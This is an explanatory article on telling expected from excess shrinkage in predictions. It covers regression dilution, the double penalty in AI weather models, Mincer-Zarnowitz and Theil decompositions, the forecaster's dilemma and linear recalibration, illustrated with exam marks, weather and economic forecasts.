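Penalties and averages distort predictions most where the training data are sparse. Suppose pupils with private tutors score 20 marks higher than their coursework suggests, and a large school adds a predictor for having a tutor to its model, with a ridge penalty of 5. If the records include 200 such pupils, the model adds about 19.5 marks to their predictions. If they include only 2, it adds 20 × 2/7, or 5.7 marks, and so predicts about 14 marks too few for these pupils.

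Tuning on overall error does little to reveal large errors in rare cases. If a model is wrong by 30 marks in one case out of 1,000, that case adds only 0.9 to the average squared error, which is hard to notice when the average is 64.

Tropical cyclones, for example, are rare on a global map, and AI weather models, which compute forecasts from patterns in decades of past weather, have generally predicted them to be too weak. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a global model trained on both general weather data and a dedicated cyclone database. The model predicted storm intensity better than specialised regional models that represent the atmosphere in far finer detail. It also predicts a range of outcomes instead of a single one, so the extra cyclone data may not explain all of the improvement.

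Having few examples from one place matters less if the model can use cases from elsewhere. Dubai's rainfall in April 2024 was unprecedented there. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* uses this event to study "gray swans", which are extreme events that are physically possible but missing from the historical record. GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model, predicted the rainfall well. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that models may handle such events if past extremes in other regions had similar dynamics.

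### Noisy predictors

Errors in measuring a predictor flatten the slope. Suppose coursework reflects a pupil's true attainment plus random marking errors. In units where the coursework scores have a variance of 1, attainment accounts for 0.8 and marking errors for 0.2. If exam marks rise by 7.5 per unit of attainment, they rise by only 7.5 × 0.8 = 6 per unit of coursework. This is regression dilution, and the factor is

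Var(true predictor) / [Var(true predictor) + Var(measurement error)].

For forecasting from coursework, 6 is the right slope. Pupils whose coursework is 2 units above average have a mean attainment only 1.6 units above average, because some of them were lucky with the marking. Their expected mark is 50 + 7.5 × 1.6 = 62, which is what a slope of 6 predicts. A forecaster who raised the slope to 7.5 would predict 65, which is 3 marks too high on average.

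The flatter slope of 6 becomes wrong when the amount of marking error changes. If two teachers mark each piece of work and the error variance halves to 0.1, the right slope rises to 7.5 × 0.8/0.9 = 6.7. A school that keeps using 6 then shrinks its predictions too much, and its recalibration slope is 1.11. If hurried marking raises the error variance to 0.8, the right slope falls to 3.75, and a slope of 6 gives predictions that vary too much.

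If attainment causes exam marks, the slope of 6 also understates the effect of raising attainment, because teaching that raises it by one unit raises marks by 7.5. A larger sample of pupils only makes the estimate of the flattened slope more precise, without correcting it.

Sivadas, Sibeck and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regression to the mean can explain saturation of geomagnetic storms* that physicists made this mistake for decades. The solar wind, a stream of charged particles from the sun, drives electric currents near the Earth. Spacecraft measure the strength of this driver about 230 Earth radii upstream, and magnetometers on the ground measure the response near the poles. In data from 1995 to 2019, the response rises in proportion to the driver when the driver is weak, then levels off as the driver gets stronger. Physicists had proposed ten theories to explain this saturation.

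Solar wind measured far upstream is only a rough guide to the wind that reaches the Earth, because the travel time varies and the wind differs from place to place and changes on the way. Sivadas and colleagues estimated that the random error is at least 30 percent of the true value. An extreme reading is therefore likely to overstate the true value, and the Earth's response is smaller than the reading suggests.

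The errors here grow with the size of the driver, and the driver has a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of high values. Together, these bend a straight line, whereas constant noise and bell-shaped data would only have made it flatter. A simulation with these errors and no physical saturation reproduced the levelling-off in the data.

The next step was regression calibration, which replaces each reading with an estimate of the average true value behind it. The response then rose in a straight line up to a driver strength of 15 millivolts per metre, and a second measure of geomagnetic activity also became linear. The method didn't assume a straight line, which makes the result more convincing, although the correction depends on estimates of the errors. There are too few data above 15 to judge the shape, and the estimate that extreme storms could have twice the expected impact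 comes from extending the line to about 25.

A forecaster who has only the upstream reading should use the curve that levels off, because it gives the average response after such a reading. An engineer who wants to know what a solar wind of a given true strength would do should use the straight line. A forecaster who gets a better measurement closer to the Earth should also use the straight line, after allowing for the remaining noise.

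### Averaging several models

Averaging forecasts usually makes them more accurate, but it can leave them too close to the overall mean. Suppose two teachers predict the exam marks from different information. Each teacher's predictions are calibrated and have a variance of 36, and the correlation between the two sets is 0.5. The average of the two predictions has a variance of 27, because the teachers' deviations from the mean partly cancel.

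When one teacher expects 62 from the coursework and the other independently expects 62 from class discussions, each has evidence that the other lacks, so their combined evidence justifies a prediction above 62. Averaging the two teachers' predictions gives an MSE of 55, compared with 64 for either teacher alone, but the average has a recalibration slope of 36/27 = 1.33. Multiplying its distance from 50 by 1.33 lowers the MSE to 52. Averaging probabilities also shrinks them too much.

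Averaging forecasts doesn't shrink predictions if the forecasters share the same information and make the same predictions. If two models differ only because of random errors in fitting, averaging reduces the useless variance those errors add, which brings the variance of the predictions closer to what the information warrants.

AI weather models are closer to sharing the same information. Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, ran ten of them from 30 starting dates and measured how much of their error variance was shared. For air flow about 5 kilometres up, the shared part was about half at one day ahead and 60 percent at five days. Averaging the models' forecasts can't remove the shared errors.

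If a forecasting system represents uncertainty correctly, the average of many possible futures it generates approaches the conditional mean. That average varies less than the individual runs, but this shrinkage is expected rather than excessive.

### Why AI weather maps look smooth

Many AI weather models predict a whole map at once and learn by minimizing the squared error at all its points. Suppose a storm brings winds 20 metres per second above normal to one square of the map. A forecast that puts the storm in the next square is wrong by 20 in both places, for a total squared error of 800, while a forecast with no storm has a total of only 400. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. If the storm is equally likely to hit either square, choosing one of them gives an average squared error of 400, while predicting 10 in both always gives 200. Training therefore favours a weak storm spread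 over both squares, even though the real storm will hit only one of them at full strength.

Any weather map is a sum of waves of different lengths, and *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) splits a forecast's squared error by wavelength. At each wavelength, the error is smallest when the ratio of the forecast's standard deviation to that of the actual weather equals the correlation between the two, the same rule as for exam marks.

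Fine detail shrinks the most, because a shift of a given distance matters more for short waves. If a forecast misplaces everything by 100 kilometres, a wave 2,000 kilometres long still has a correlation of 0.95 with the actual wave. The correlation is 0.81 for a wave 1,000 kilometres long and zero for one of 400 kilometres, so the forecast that minimises squared error leaves the 400-kilometre wave out completely.

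Subich and colleagues found that GraphCast's five-day forecasts for 2022 lacked a quarter of the real variance at wavelengths of about 1,250 kilometres, and more at shorter wavelengths, although the model's grid points are only about 28 kilometres apart. Its five-day forecast of Hurricane Ian put the storm within about 125 kilometres of its actual position but made it far too weak. Across that summer's tropical cyclones, the intensity error grew with lead time.

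Other AI models lose fine detail too. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and physics-based models from weather centres around the world on 122 ten-day forecasts for 2024. By day 10, every AI model had too little wind energy at scales finer than about 2,000 kilometres, while most of the physics-based models had realistic amounts.

The comparison also shows that smoothing can reduce error. The model from the China Meteorological Administration had the smallest temperature errors after day 7, and it was also the smoothest, missing energy at wavelengths of about 8,000 kilometres and shorter. Its training included forecasts out to day 10. The German weather service's model, trained only on three-hour steps, kept the most detail, but its errors grew faster. Some centres steer a physics-based model toward the large-scale patterns of an AI forecast. These combinations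 restored realistic detail but had temperature errors 0.1 to 0.2 degrees larger than the AI forecasts that guided them.

Most of this smoothing may be expected shrinkage. When Subich and colleagues followed a coarser version of GraphCast through training, the standard deviation ratio at a wavelength of 400 kilometres stayed close to the correlation, as minimizing squared error requires. Such a map estimates the average weather well but doesn't look much like any weather that could occur. Estimating the likely strength of a storm requires other information, such as the many possible maps that generative weather models produce.

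#### Record-breaking weather

Zhang and colleagues believe that AI weather models are also unable to predict beyond their training data. They tested three AI models on heat, cold and wind events in 2020 that broke records set between 1979 and 2017. Two of the three predicted temperature better overall than HRES, the leading physics-based model, at most lead times. On the record-breaking events, HRES was better almost everywhere. The AI models underestimated both heat and cold, and their error grew almost in a straight line with the margin by which the record was broken, as if the forecasts had a soft cap.

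A forecast with no cap gives the same straight-line pattern. The school's faultless forecast is about 13 marks too low for pupils who scored 70 and about 26 marks too low for those who scored 90. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Beyond the record*, and it leaves the pattern as only weak evidence of a cap.

To address this problem, Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on cases where the forecast, rather than the observed weather, exceeded the old record. This is the right way to group the cases, and HRES still did better, but the result may depend on the reference data used to measure errors. Van Velthoven and colleagues examined 2020 forecasts made two days ahead. On temperature records, the AI models had smaller errors when the reference was ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on which they were trained, while HRES had smaller errors when the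 reference was its own starting data. On observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference.

If the training data impose a cap, it should also affect AI models that predict a range of outcomes, since they learn from much the same history. Zhang and colleagues expected this. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four such models on records broken in 2022, using a score that counts false alarms as well as missed records. Two days ahead, all four beat the leading physics-based ensemble, by 18 to 34 percent for heat and 34 to 41 percent for cold. For wind, three were 16 to 19 percent better and one was 29 percent worse. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) reports that 39 to 45 percent of observed heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 21 percent for two AI ensembles.

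These results make a general cap unlikely for heat, though the evidence on the most extreme events is thin because only 28 of the heat cases in 2022 beat the old record by more than twice the usual year-to-year variation. The single-forecast models also seem to contain more information than their weak extremes suggest. After *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same statistical recalibration to each model's forecasts, GraphCast predicted records better than HRES for every variable and lead time in the study.

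### How overfitting hides shrinkage

An overfitted model has fitted chance patterns in its training data, so its predictions for new cases vary too much. Suppose the school uses ten coursework scores instead of one, with the same total R² of 0.36, and fits a model by least squares to data from 100 past pupils. Chance errors in the ten slopes add about 7 to the predictions' variance of 36, and the recalibration slope for new pupils falls to about 0.83. Collins and Riley warn in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers* (2020) that medical models fitted this way give new patients predictions that are too extreme, especially if there are many predictors and few patients.

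A model can both overfit and shrink its predictions too much, and the two errors can partly cancel. Averaging a forest's trees pulls predictions toward the middle, while each tree fits the noise in its training cases. The forest looks more accurate than it is on those cases because many trees have stored each case's outcome. Xu and colleagues found their forest much more accurate on the places used for training than on others. For the same reason, the bias in Malhotra and Karanicolas's fully grown trees did not show up on the training data.

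A random forest's training errors are too small to use for estimating its bias. But each tree's random resample leaves out about 37 percent of the cases, so a forecaster can predict every case using only the trees trained without it. Chen and colleagues estimate the bias from the errors of these "out-of-bag" predictions.

With ridge regression, the training data mislead in the opposite direction. For one predictor, the recalibration slope on the training cases is always (Σx² + k)/Σx², which is above 1 for any positive penalty k. The school with 20 past pupils and the best penalty would get a slope of 1.09 and might conclude that it had shrunk its predictions too much. For new pupils, the slope averages 1, so stretching the predictions would make them worse.

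## How to tell expected shrinkage from excess shrinkage

Suppose three forecasters predict the same pupils' exam marks from the same coursework. The marks still have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The forecasters rank the pupils in the same order, and each set of predictions has a correlation of 0.6 with the marks. They differ only in how far from 50 their predictions are. For a pupil whose coursework is 2 standard deviations above average, the cautious forecaster predicts 56, the calibrated forecaster 62 and the bold forecaster 70.

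| | Cautious | Calibrated | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD of predictions | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| SD of predictions ÷ SD of marks | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Correlation, r | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Recalibration slope | 2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Outcome slope | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| MSE | 73 | 64 | 80 |

Both slopes start from the covariance of marks and predictions, which is the average product of their distances from their means and equals r × SD(y) × SD(ŷ). A regression slope is the covariance divided by the variance of the variable on the horizontal axis. The recalibration slope has the predictions there, and the outcome slope has the marks:

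recalibration slope = r × SD(y)/SD(ŷ)

outcome slope = r × SD(ŷ)/SD(y).

When predictions and marks have the same mean, the MSE is the variance of their difference:

MSE = Var(y) + Var(ŷ) − 2r × SD(y) × SD(ŷ).

For the cautious forecaster this is 100 + 9 − 36 = 73. Completing the square turns the same formula into

MSE = (1 − r²) × Var(y) + (SD(ŷ) − r × SD(y))².

The first term is 64 for all three forecasters because it depends only on the correlation. The second term is the squared difference between the predictions' standard deviation and 6, which is 9 for the cautious forecaster, 0 for the calibrated one and 16 for the bold one.

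It follows from the formula that a variance ratio below 1 does not by itself show excess shrinkage. The calibrated forecaster's predictions have 36 percent of the marks' variance, and any change to their spread would make them worse. The bold forecaster's predictions have the same variance as the marks but the largest MSE of the three. Predictions have shrunk too much if the ratio of their standard deviation to that of the marks is below r, their correlation with the marks, and they vary too much if it is above r. A ratio of 0.6 would be too low if r were 0.9 and too high if r were 0.3.

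The outcome slope is below 1 for all three forecasters, so it can't distinguish them either. The two slopes multiply to r², so stretching the predictions raises the outcome slope and lowers the other. At this correlation, an outcome slope of 1 would require predictions with a standard deviation of 16.7. Their MSE would be 178, worse than the 100 from predicting 50 for everybody. Lee and Chen still call predictions "well calibrated" when their outcome slope is 1, because they want to use the predictions as data in later analyses. Predictions can meet both definitions only if they are perfect.

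A reader who knows both the outcome slope and r can check for excess shrinkage, because r² divided by the outcome slope is the recalibration slope. Suppose a study reports only an outcome slope of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.9. The recalibration slope is then 0.81/0.5 = 1.62, so the predictions have shrunk far too much. If the correlation were 0.7, the same outcome slope would be about right, because the recalibration slope would be 0.49/0.5 = 0.98.

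### Errors grouped by outcome and by prediction

Many evaluators sort cases by outcome and then look at the errors. For pupils who scored 70, the average prediction was 53.6 from the cautious forecaster, 57.2 from the calibrated one and 62 from the bold one. Such an evaluator would report that all three underpredict high marks and would probably prefer the bold forecaster.

The results change when the evaluator sorts pupils by their predictions. When the cautious forecaster predicted 56, pupils averaged 62 in the exam, so the predictions were 6 marks too low. When the calibrated forecaster predicted 62, pupils also averaged 62. When the bold forecaster predicted 70, pupils again averaged 62, so the predictions were 8 marks too high.

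The signs of the errors behave the same way. If marks and predictions follow bell curves, the shares of pupils whose mark was higher than their prediction are:

| | Cautious | Calibrated | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among pupils who scored above 50 | 91% | 80% | 65% |
| Among pupils with a prediction above 50 | 61% | 50% | 35% |

Among pupils with high marks, most predictions are too low, even from the forecaster who exaggerates. Among pupils with high predictions, half are too low for the calibrated forecaster, more than half for the cautious one and less than half for the bold one. *Forecast Evaluation and Combination* (Diebold and Lopez, 1995) describes a formal test that uses this principle. The evaluator takes something the forecaster knew, such as the prediction itself, subtracts its average, multiplies the result by the forecast error, and counts how many products are positive. For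 a good forecast, about half should be. The test requires errors that are independent and have a median of zero, but they need not be bell-shaped, so it suits short records. However, it ignores the size of the errors, and with 100 pupils it would only just detect the cautious forecaster's 61 percent.

Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, considers a supermarket that forecasts the daily sales of about 10,000 items. Each forecast is an expected number of sales, and actual sales vary randomly around it. Tichy assumes the forecasts are perfect, so any apparent bias must come from the method of evaluation.

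Suppose expected sales across the items follow a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, with a mean of 5 and a variance of 5. By Bayes' rule, the average forecast for items that sold s pieces is (5 + s)/2. The average forecast was 10 for items that sold 15 pieces and 2.5 for items that sold nothing. Yet items with a forecast of 10 sell 10 on average. As Tichy points out, a forecast of expected sales can't be negative, so every item that sold nothing must look overforecast.

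The forecast a good forecaster should have made before a given outcome therefore depends on what usually happens. Tichy's example is a midday temperature of 10 degrees Celsius, for which the forecast was probably too low in Oslo in January and too high in Dallas in July.

Comparing the overall average prediction with the average outcome avoids this trap but is a weak test. A supermarket could shuffle its forecasts among items at random without changing the result. Tichy recommends grouping cases with similar predictions into buckets and comparing the average prediction with the average outcome in each. Narrower buckets show more detail, but their averages are less reliable because they contain fewer cases.

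### Judging forecasters on extreme events

The public often looks at forecasts only after a disaster. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter over the lack of a warning before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses this case among others to show that judging forecasts only after extreme outcomes rewards people who always predict calamity.

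They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a part that a forecaster could know, with variance 1/3, and an unpredictable part, with variance 2/3. The "perfect" forecaster predicts the knowable part. The "unconditional" forecaster always predicts 0, the long-run average. The "extremist" always adds 2.5 to the perfect forecast. The table gives each forecaster's MSE on all cases and on the top 5 percent of outcomes, those above 1.64.

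| | All cases | Top 5 percent of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist's forecasts are by far the worst overall but the best on extreme events. Outcomes in the top 5 percent average about 2.1. The perfect forecasts for those cases average about 0.7, a third as much, because the outcomes were extreme mostly due to their unpredictable part. The extremist's forecasts average about 3.2, which is too high but closer to the outcomes.

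The same thing happens in the school example. Among the top 5 percent of pupils, the MSE is 301 for the cautious forecaster, 203 for the calibrated one and 134 for the bold one. Judging the forecasters only on these pupils would favor the bold one, whose predictions are the worst overall.

The dilemma arises when outcomes are hard to predict. Lerch and colleagues find that when the predictable part of an outcome makes up most of its variance, the perfect forecast also scores best on the extreme cases. Grouping by prediction avoids the dilemma however predictable the outcomes are, so an evaluator who cares about high marks can look at pupils with high predictions.

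That still leaves out the extreme events that nobody predicted. Scoring forecast distributions can include them. A common score, the continuous ranked probability score, takes each possible threshold and squares the difference between the forecast probability that the outcome will be at or below it and what happened (1 if the outcome was at or below it, 0 if not), then adds up the squares over all thresholds. Lerch and colleagues describe a version that counts only the thresholds in the range of interest, such as those above 1.64, but still scores every case, so false alarms worsen the score. Under this version, the extremist came last with 0.575, while the perfect forecast scored 0.018 and the unconditional one 0.019 (lower is better).

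Giving more weight in an ordinary score to the cases that turned out extreme brings the dilemma back, because the forecaster then gets the best expected score by exaggerating the probability of those outcomes. Focusing on the extremes can also waste evidence. Lerch and colleagues simulated comparisons of a bell-curve forecast with a heavier-tailed one. When the range of interest lay far out in the tail, a test using the ordinary logarithmic score on all outcomes picked the right forecast much more often than tests using scores focused on the tail.

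### The Mincer-Zarnowitz regression

Bucket averages show whether predictions are right at each level. A regression condenses them into two numbers. Mincer and Zarnowitz fitted the line

y = α + β × ŷ + v,

where v is what the line leaves unexplained. They put the prediction on the right because it is available before the outcome. If the predictions are right on average and have the right spread, α is 0 and β, the recalibration slope, is 1.

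The error y − ŷ equals α + (β − 1) × ŷ + v. Least squares makes v average zero and have no correlation with ŷ, so the MSE splits into three parts:

MSE = (mean error)² + (1 − β)² × Var(ŷ) + (1 − r²) × Var(y).

Mincer and Zarnowitz call these the mean, slope and residual components. The cautious forecaster's MSE of 73 is 0 + 9 + 64, and the bold forecaster's MSE of 80 is 0 + 16 + 64. Suppose the exam is easier than usual, so the calibrated forecaster's predictions are 3 marks too low on average. The calibrated forecaster's MSE is then 9 + 0 + 64, which is also 73. Although this matches the cautious forecaster's MSE, the cautious forecaster should double each prediction's distance from 50, while the calibrated forecaster should add 3 marks to each prediction.

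The intercept α is easy to misread. The cautious forecaster's line is y = −50 + 2ŷ, and the bold forecaster's is y = 20 + 0.6ŷ. Both intercepts look like large biases, but both forecasters are right on average. The intercept is the line's value at a prediction of 0, far from any prediction they make. Mincer and Zarnowitz therefore test α = 0 and β = 1 together. The test compares the sum of squared errors of the raw predictions, S₀, with the sum left after fitting the line, S₁. With n cases,

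F = [(S₀ − S₁)/2] / [S₁/(n − 2)],

and a large F means that the line improves the predictions by more than chance would. If the joint test rejects, the evaluator then tests separately whether the mean error is zero and whether β is 1.

A forecast can pass the test without being the best possible one. A forecaster who ignores the mock exam can have a slope of 1, as long as the predictions use the coursework well. Diebold and Lopez call this partial optimality, meaning that the errors are unpredictable from some of the available information but perhaps not from all of it. An evaluator can look for unused information by regressing the errors on other things the forecaster could have known, such as the mock exam. If the errors are related to the mock exam, the predictions should use it, which will also make them vary more.

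### Why good forecasts underestimate changes

Mincer and Zarnowitz applied their regression to forecasts of the US economy for 1953 to 1963 by business economists, banks, corporations and magazines. When a series rises every year, almost any sensible forecast of its level will correlate very highly with it, so the forecasts of levels looked excellent. In one set, the forecasts of gross national product (GNP) had a recalibration slope of 0.96 and an r² of 0.99. One set of forecasts of consumer spending had an r² of 0.995, but its MSE was nearly three times that of extrapolating the series from its own past.

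Changes from the previous year are a harder test than levels. For the same GNP forecasts, the slope fell from 0.96 for levels to 0.75 for changes, and r² fell from 0.99 to 0.81. Clements (2017), in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*, adds that when a series wanders without returning to a fixed average, the standard significance tests in these regressions are reliable for changes but not for levels.

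Good forecasts of change vary less than the actual changes. By Mincer and Zarnowitz's theorem, this must be true if the forecast error is uncorrelated with the predicted change. The predicted change is the forecast minus last year's value, so the error should be uncorrelated with both the forecast and last year's value. A forecaster whose errors depend on last year's value has left information unused, and the predicted changes can then vary too much even if regressing actual levels on forecast levels gives a slope of 1.

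The theorem is about the typical size of changes, and it doesn't imply that a good forecaster underestimates most of them. Suppose forecasts of change are calibrated and their errors are symmetric around zero. Then in half of all cases the actual change goes further in the predicted direction than the forecast did. The other half are overestimates and forecasts in the wrong direction. If changes average zero and have a correlation of 0.6 with the forecasts, 50 percent of forecasts are underestimates, 20 percent are overestimates and 30 percent are in the wrong direction. Someone who leaves out the wrong-direction forecasts will count five underestimates for every two overestimates, even though the forecasts are calibrated.

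The right benchmark is for half of all forecasts to be underestimates. Of the Dutch Central Planning Bureau forecasts that Theil studied, 65 percent were underestimates. This is better evidence that the Bureau predicted too little change than his finding that predictions averaged 70 percent of the actual changes. But we can't tell from this whether the Bureau pulled its forecasts toward the average or just expected too little growth. The 134 forecasts also covered 23 variables in only six years, and a surprise boom would have raised many of those variables together.

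Mincer and Zarnowitz calculated a probability of only 0.004 that chance would produce 43 or more underestimates among the 64 increases in GNP. That figure overstates the evidence for two reasons. The 64 increases come from eight sets of forecasts for the same eleven years, so they are far from independent. The count also covers only years in which GNP rose, so it selects cases by outcome. Forecasters underestimated 3 of the 14 decreases, overestimated 4 and got the direction wrong in the other 7. Of all 78 changes, they underestimated 46, or 59 percent.

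The average changes support Mincer and Zarnowitz's view that forecasters mostly expected too little growth. GNP rose by an average of $19.8 billion a year, while three sets of forecasts predicted average rises of $11.3 billion, $17.5 billion and $22.8 billion. Underestimates were less common in series with weaker trends. For industrial production, forecasters underestimated 28 of 57 increases.

If excess shrinkage had caused the shortfall, the predicted changes would have varied too little. In six of the nine sets, they varied more than the actual changes. The table shows the other three sets and one of these six. GNP and spending are in billions of dollars, and industrial production is in index points.

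| Predicted series | SD of predicted changes | SD of actual changes | Ratio of SDs | r | Recalibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNP | 13.4 | 14.1 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Plant and equipment spending | 2.2 | 3.5 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Industrial production | 5.0 | 8.6 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 1.30 |
| Consumer spending | 8.3 | 4.9 | 1.69 | 0.90 | 0.53 |

A low variance ratio can wrongly suggest excess shrinkage. The forecasts of plant and equipment spending had only about 40 percent of the actual variance, but the ratio of standard deviations was above r, so if anything they varied too much. Only the industrial production forecasts seem to vary too little. With 10 or 11 years of data, the slopes for GNP, plant and equipment, and industrial production are all within sampling error of 1, so the data don't establish that any of the three sets varies too much or too little.

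The consumer spending forecasts had a slope significantly below 1, and the slope component made up 67 percent of their MSE. The forecasts correlated highly with the outcomes but exaggerated the changes. Three of the nine slopes differed from 1 at the 10 percent significance level, all of them below 1. The data may partly explain the low slopes. Forecasters knew the previous year's value only from an early estimate, and errors in that estimate add variance to the predicted changes and lower the slope.

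### Theil's variance share

Another way of splitting the MSE, also due to Theil, gives the opposite advice about spread. It is

MSE = (mean error)² + (SD(y) − SD(ŷ))² + 2(1 − r) × SD(y) × SD(ŷ).

Dividing each term by the MSE gives the bias, variance and covariance shares, which widely used statistical software prints. The Economics Network's *Forecast Evaluation using Theil's Inequality Coefficients*, a guide for economics teachers, reports the usual advice that the bias and variance shares should be close to zero. The table applies both splits to the three forecasters.

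| | Cautious | Calibrated | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance term | 49 | 16 | 0 |
| Covariance term | 24 | 48 | 80 |
| Variance share of MSE | 67% | 25% | 0% |
| Slope component | 9 | 0 | 16 |
| Residual component | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Slope share of MSE | 12% | 0% | 20% |

An evaluator who went by the variance share would choose the bold forecaster, who has the largest MSE, and would tell the calibrated forecaster to spread the predictions out. Both splits are algebraically correct, but zero is the wrong target for the variance term. The term is zero only when predictions vary as much as outcomes, and good predictions vary less.

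The econometricians Clive Granger and Paul Newbold made this objection in 1973. According to Clements, they criticised the whole practice of comparing the distribution of a forecast series with that of the actual series, and recommended studying the forecast errors instead. Diebold and Lopez give the extreme case of a series that is pure noise around a fixed average. The best forecast is always that average, yet the variance share is 100 percent.

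The Economics Network illustrates the objection with ten outcomes that alternate between −1 and 1. One forecast is 0 in every period except the last. Its variance share is 96 percent, but its slope share is 9 percent. Another forecast is three times the outcome in every period. Its MSE is four times that of the first forecast, and both of its shares are 100 percent because all of its error comes from exaggerating the outcomes.

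Correcting a large recalibration slope may reduce the MSE only slightly. The nearly constant forecast has a slope of 11, but its predictions vary so little that a perfect linear correction would remove just 9 percent of the MSE in this sample. An evaluator therefore needs both the slope, which shows the direction of the error, and the slope component, which shows how much that error adds to the MSE.

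Like the variance share, some newer scores are flawed because they are higher when predictions vary as much as the outcomes. One is the Kling-Gupta score, which hydrologists use to judge models of river flow.

### Checking real forecasts

These checks need cases that were not used to fit or tune the model. A least-squares model has a recalibration slope of exactly 1 and a mean error of exactly 0 on its own training data, however badly it has overfitted. If the model will forecast the future, the test cases should come from after the training period. The evaluator should also avoid selecting cases by outcome. A hospital does this unintentionally if it records results only for patients who come back ill.

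#### Sampling error

A recalibration slope from a small sample is very uncertain. When the errors are independent and have the same spread at every prediction, its standard error is about

β × √[(1 − r²)/(n × r²)].

For the calibrated forecaster, the standard error of the slope is 0.30 with 20 pupils and 0.13 with 100. If the correlation were 0.2 instead of 0.6, it would be 0.49 with 100 pupils, and the slope would be almost uninformative.

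The joint test has the same problem. Suppose the school has a sample in which the cautious forecaster's figures match those in the table exactly. With 20 pupils, F is 1.3, below the 3.6 needed to reject at the 5 percent level, even though the forecaster halved every distance from the average. With 100 pupils, F is 6.9 and the threshold is 3.1, so the test rejects. Passing with 20 cases is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster's predictions are not shrunk too much.

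Small departures from a slope of 1 are hard to detect, but they add little error. The school would need about 860 pupils to distinguish a slope of 1.1 from 1 by two standard errors. That slope would add only 0.3 to an MSE of 64.

#### Curved patterns

Predictions can have a slope of 1 and a mean error of 0 even when their average error follows a curve. Suppose pupils predicted to score 50 average 1.8 marks less than their prediction, while pupils predicted to score 38 or 62 average 5.4 marks more than theirs. Adding 0.05 × [(ŷ − 50)² − 36] to the average mark produces this pattern. The errors at the two ends tilt the regression line equally in opposite directions, so the line is still y = ŷ. The predictions therefore pass the joint test, but the curve adds 6.5 to the MSE.

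Bucket averages would reveal whether shrinkage varies across the range of predictions. So would a regression of the errors on the predictions, their squares and perhaps their cubes, as Diebold and Lopez suggest. If the coefficient on the squared term is clearly different from zero, a straight-line correction won't be enough. Methods that average past outcomes, such as random forests, often have this problem because they shrink predictions most near the ends of their range.

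#### Dependence over time

When long-range forecasts cover overlapping periods, their errors are correlated. If each quarter a forecaster predicts growth over the next four, consecutive forecasts cover three of the same quarters, so a single recession causes errors in several forecasts. Forty such forecasts contain roughly as much independent evidence as ten, so a standard error that treats them as independent will be far too small.

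Diebold and Lopez describe a simple way to handle overlapping forecast errors. For forecasts four quarters ahead, the evaluator splits the errors into four series, each containing every fourth error, so that the errors within a series do not overlap. The evaluator tests each series at a quarter of the chosen significance level, such as 1.25 percent instead of 5, and rejects the forecasts if any of the four results is significant. The method is cautious and will miss some real faults. A regression on all the data, with standard errors that allow for the overlap, uses more of the evidence but needs a longer record to be reliable.

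Cases from the same year can also depend on each other. If the exam is unusually hard, every pupil's error shifts in the same direction, so 300 pupils from one year are poor evidence about the next. It is safer to use records from several years and calculate standard errors by year.

#### An order for the checks

1. Collect predictions and outcomes for all held-out cases, without selecting any by outcome. For a series with a strong trend, use changes.
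2. Compare the average prediction with the average outcome. A constant correction will fix a difference here.
3. Put the cases into buckets by prediction, and plot the average outcome in each bucket against the average prediction. Look for curves and for problems at the ends.
4. Regress outcomes on predictions, with a standard error that allows for dependence. A slope reliably above 1 means excess shrinkage, and one reliably below 1 means that the predictions vary too much.
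5. Calculate the slope component of the MSE to see whether a correction is worth making.
6. If the slope is close to 1 and the buckets show no curve, leave the spread of the predictions alone and look for information that the forecaster hasn't used.
7. Test any forecast distribution separately with coverage and rank checks, because a recalibration slope of 1 is compatible with intervals that are much too narrow.

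## Correcting excess shrinkage by recalibration

A forecaster who finds a recalibration slope reliably above 1 can use the same regression to correct the predictions. The simplest correction takes three steps.

1. Collect predictions and outcomes for cases that the model did not see in training.
2. Regress the outcomes on the predictions. The fitted line has the recalibration slope b and the intercept a = average outcome − b × average prediction.
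3. Replace each new prediction ŷ with a + bŷ.

Recalibrating the cautious forecaster's predictions with the line y = −50 + 2ŷ changes a prediction of 56 to 62 and a prediction of 47 to 44. This raises the standard deviation of the predictions from 3 to 6 and lowers the MSE from 73 to 64.

The corrected predictions still vary less than the marks, which have a standard deviation of 10. That gap is expected shrinkage, and stretching the predictions further would raise the MSE again. Distribution matching closes the gap anyway, because it aims to match the whole distribution of observations rather than minimize the error in each case. Belitz and Stackelberg (2021), in *Evaluation of six methods for correcting bias in estimates*, rated it best for tree models when they also scored how well the distributions matched.

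Recalibrating with a line of positive slope doesn't change the ranking of the cases or the correlation between predictions and outcomes, so it can't make up for missing information. *Predicting Micropollutant Removal in Wastewater Treatment Based on Molecular Structure* used a line to correct a random forest that predicts how much of a chemical passes through a treatment plant. The corrected predictions had an R² of only 0.22 on new data.

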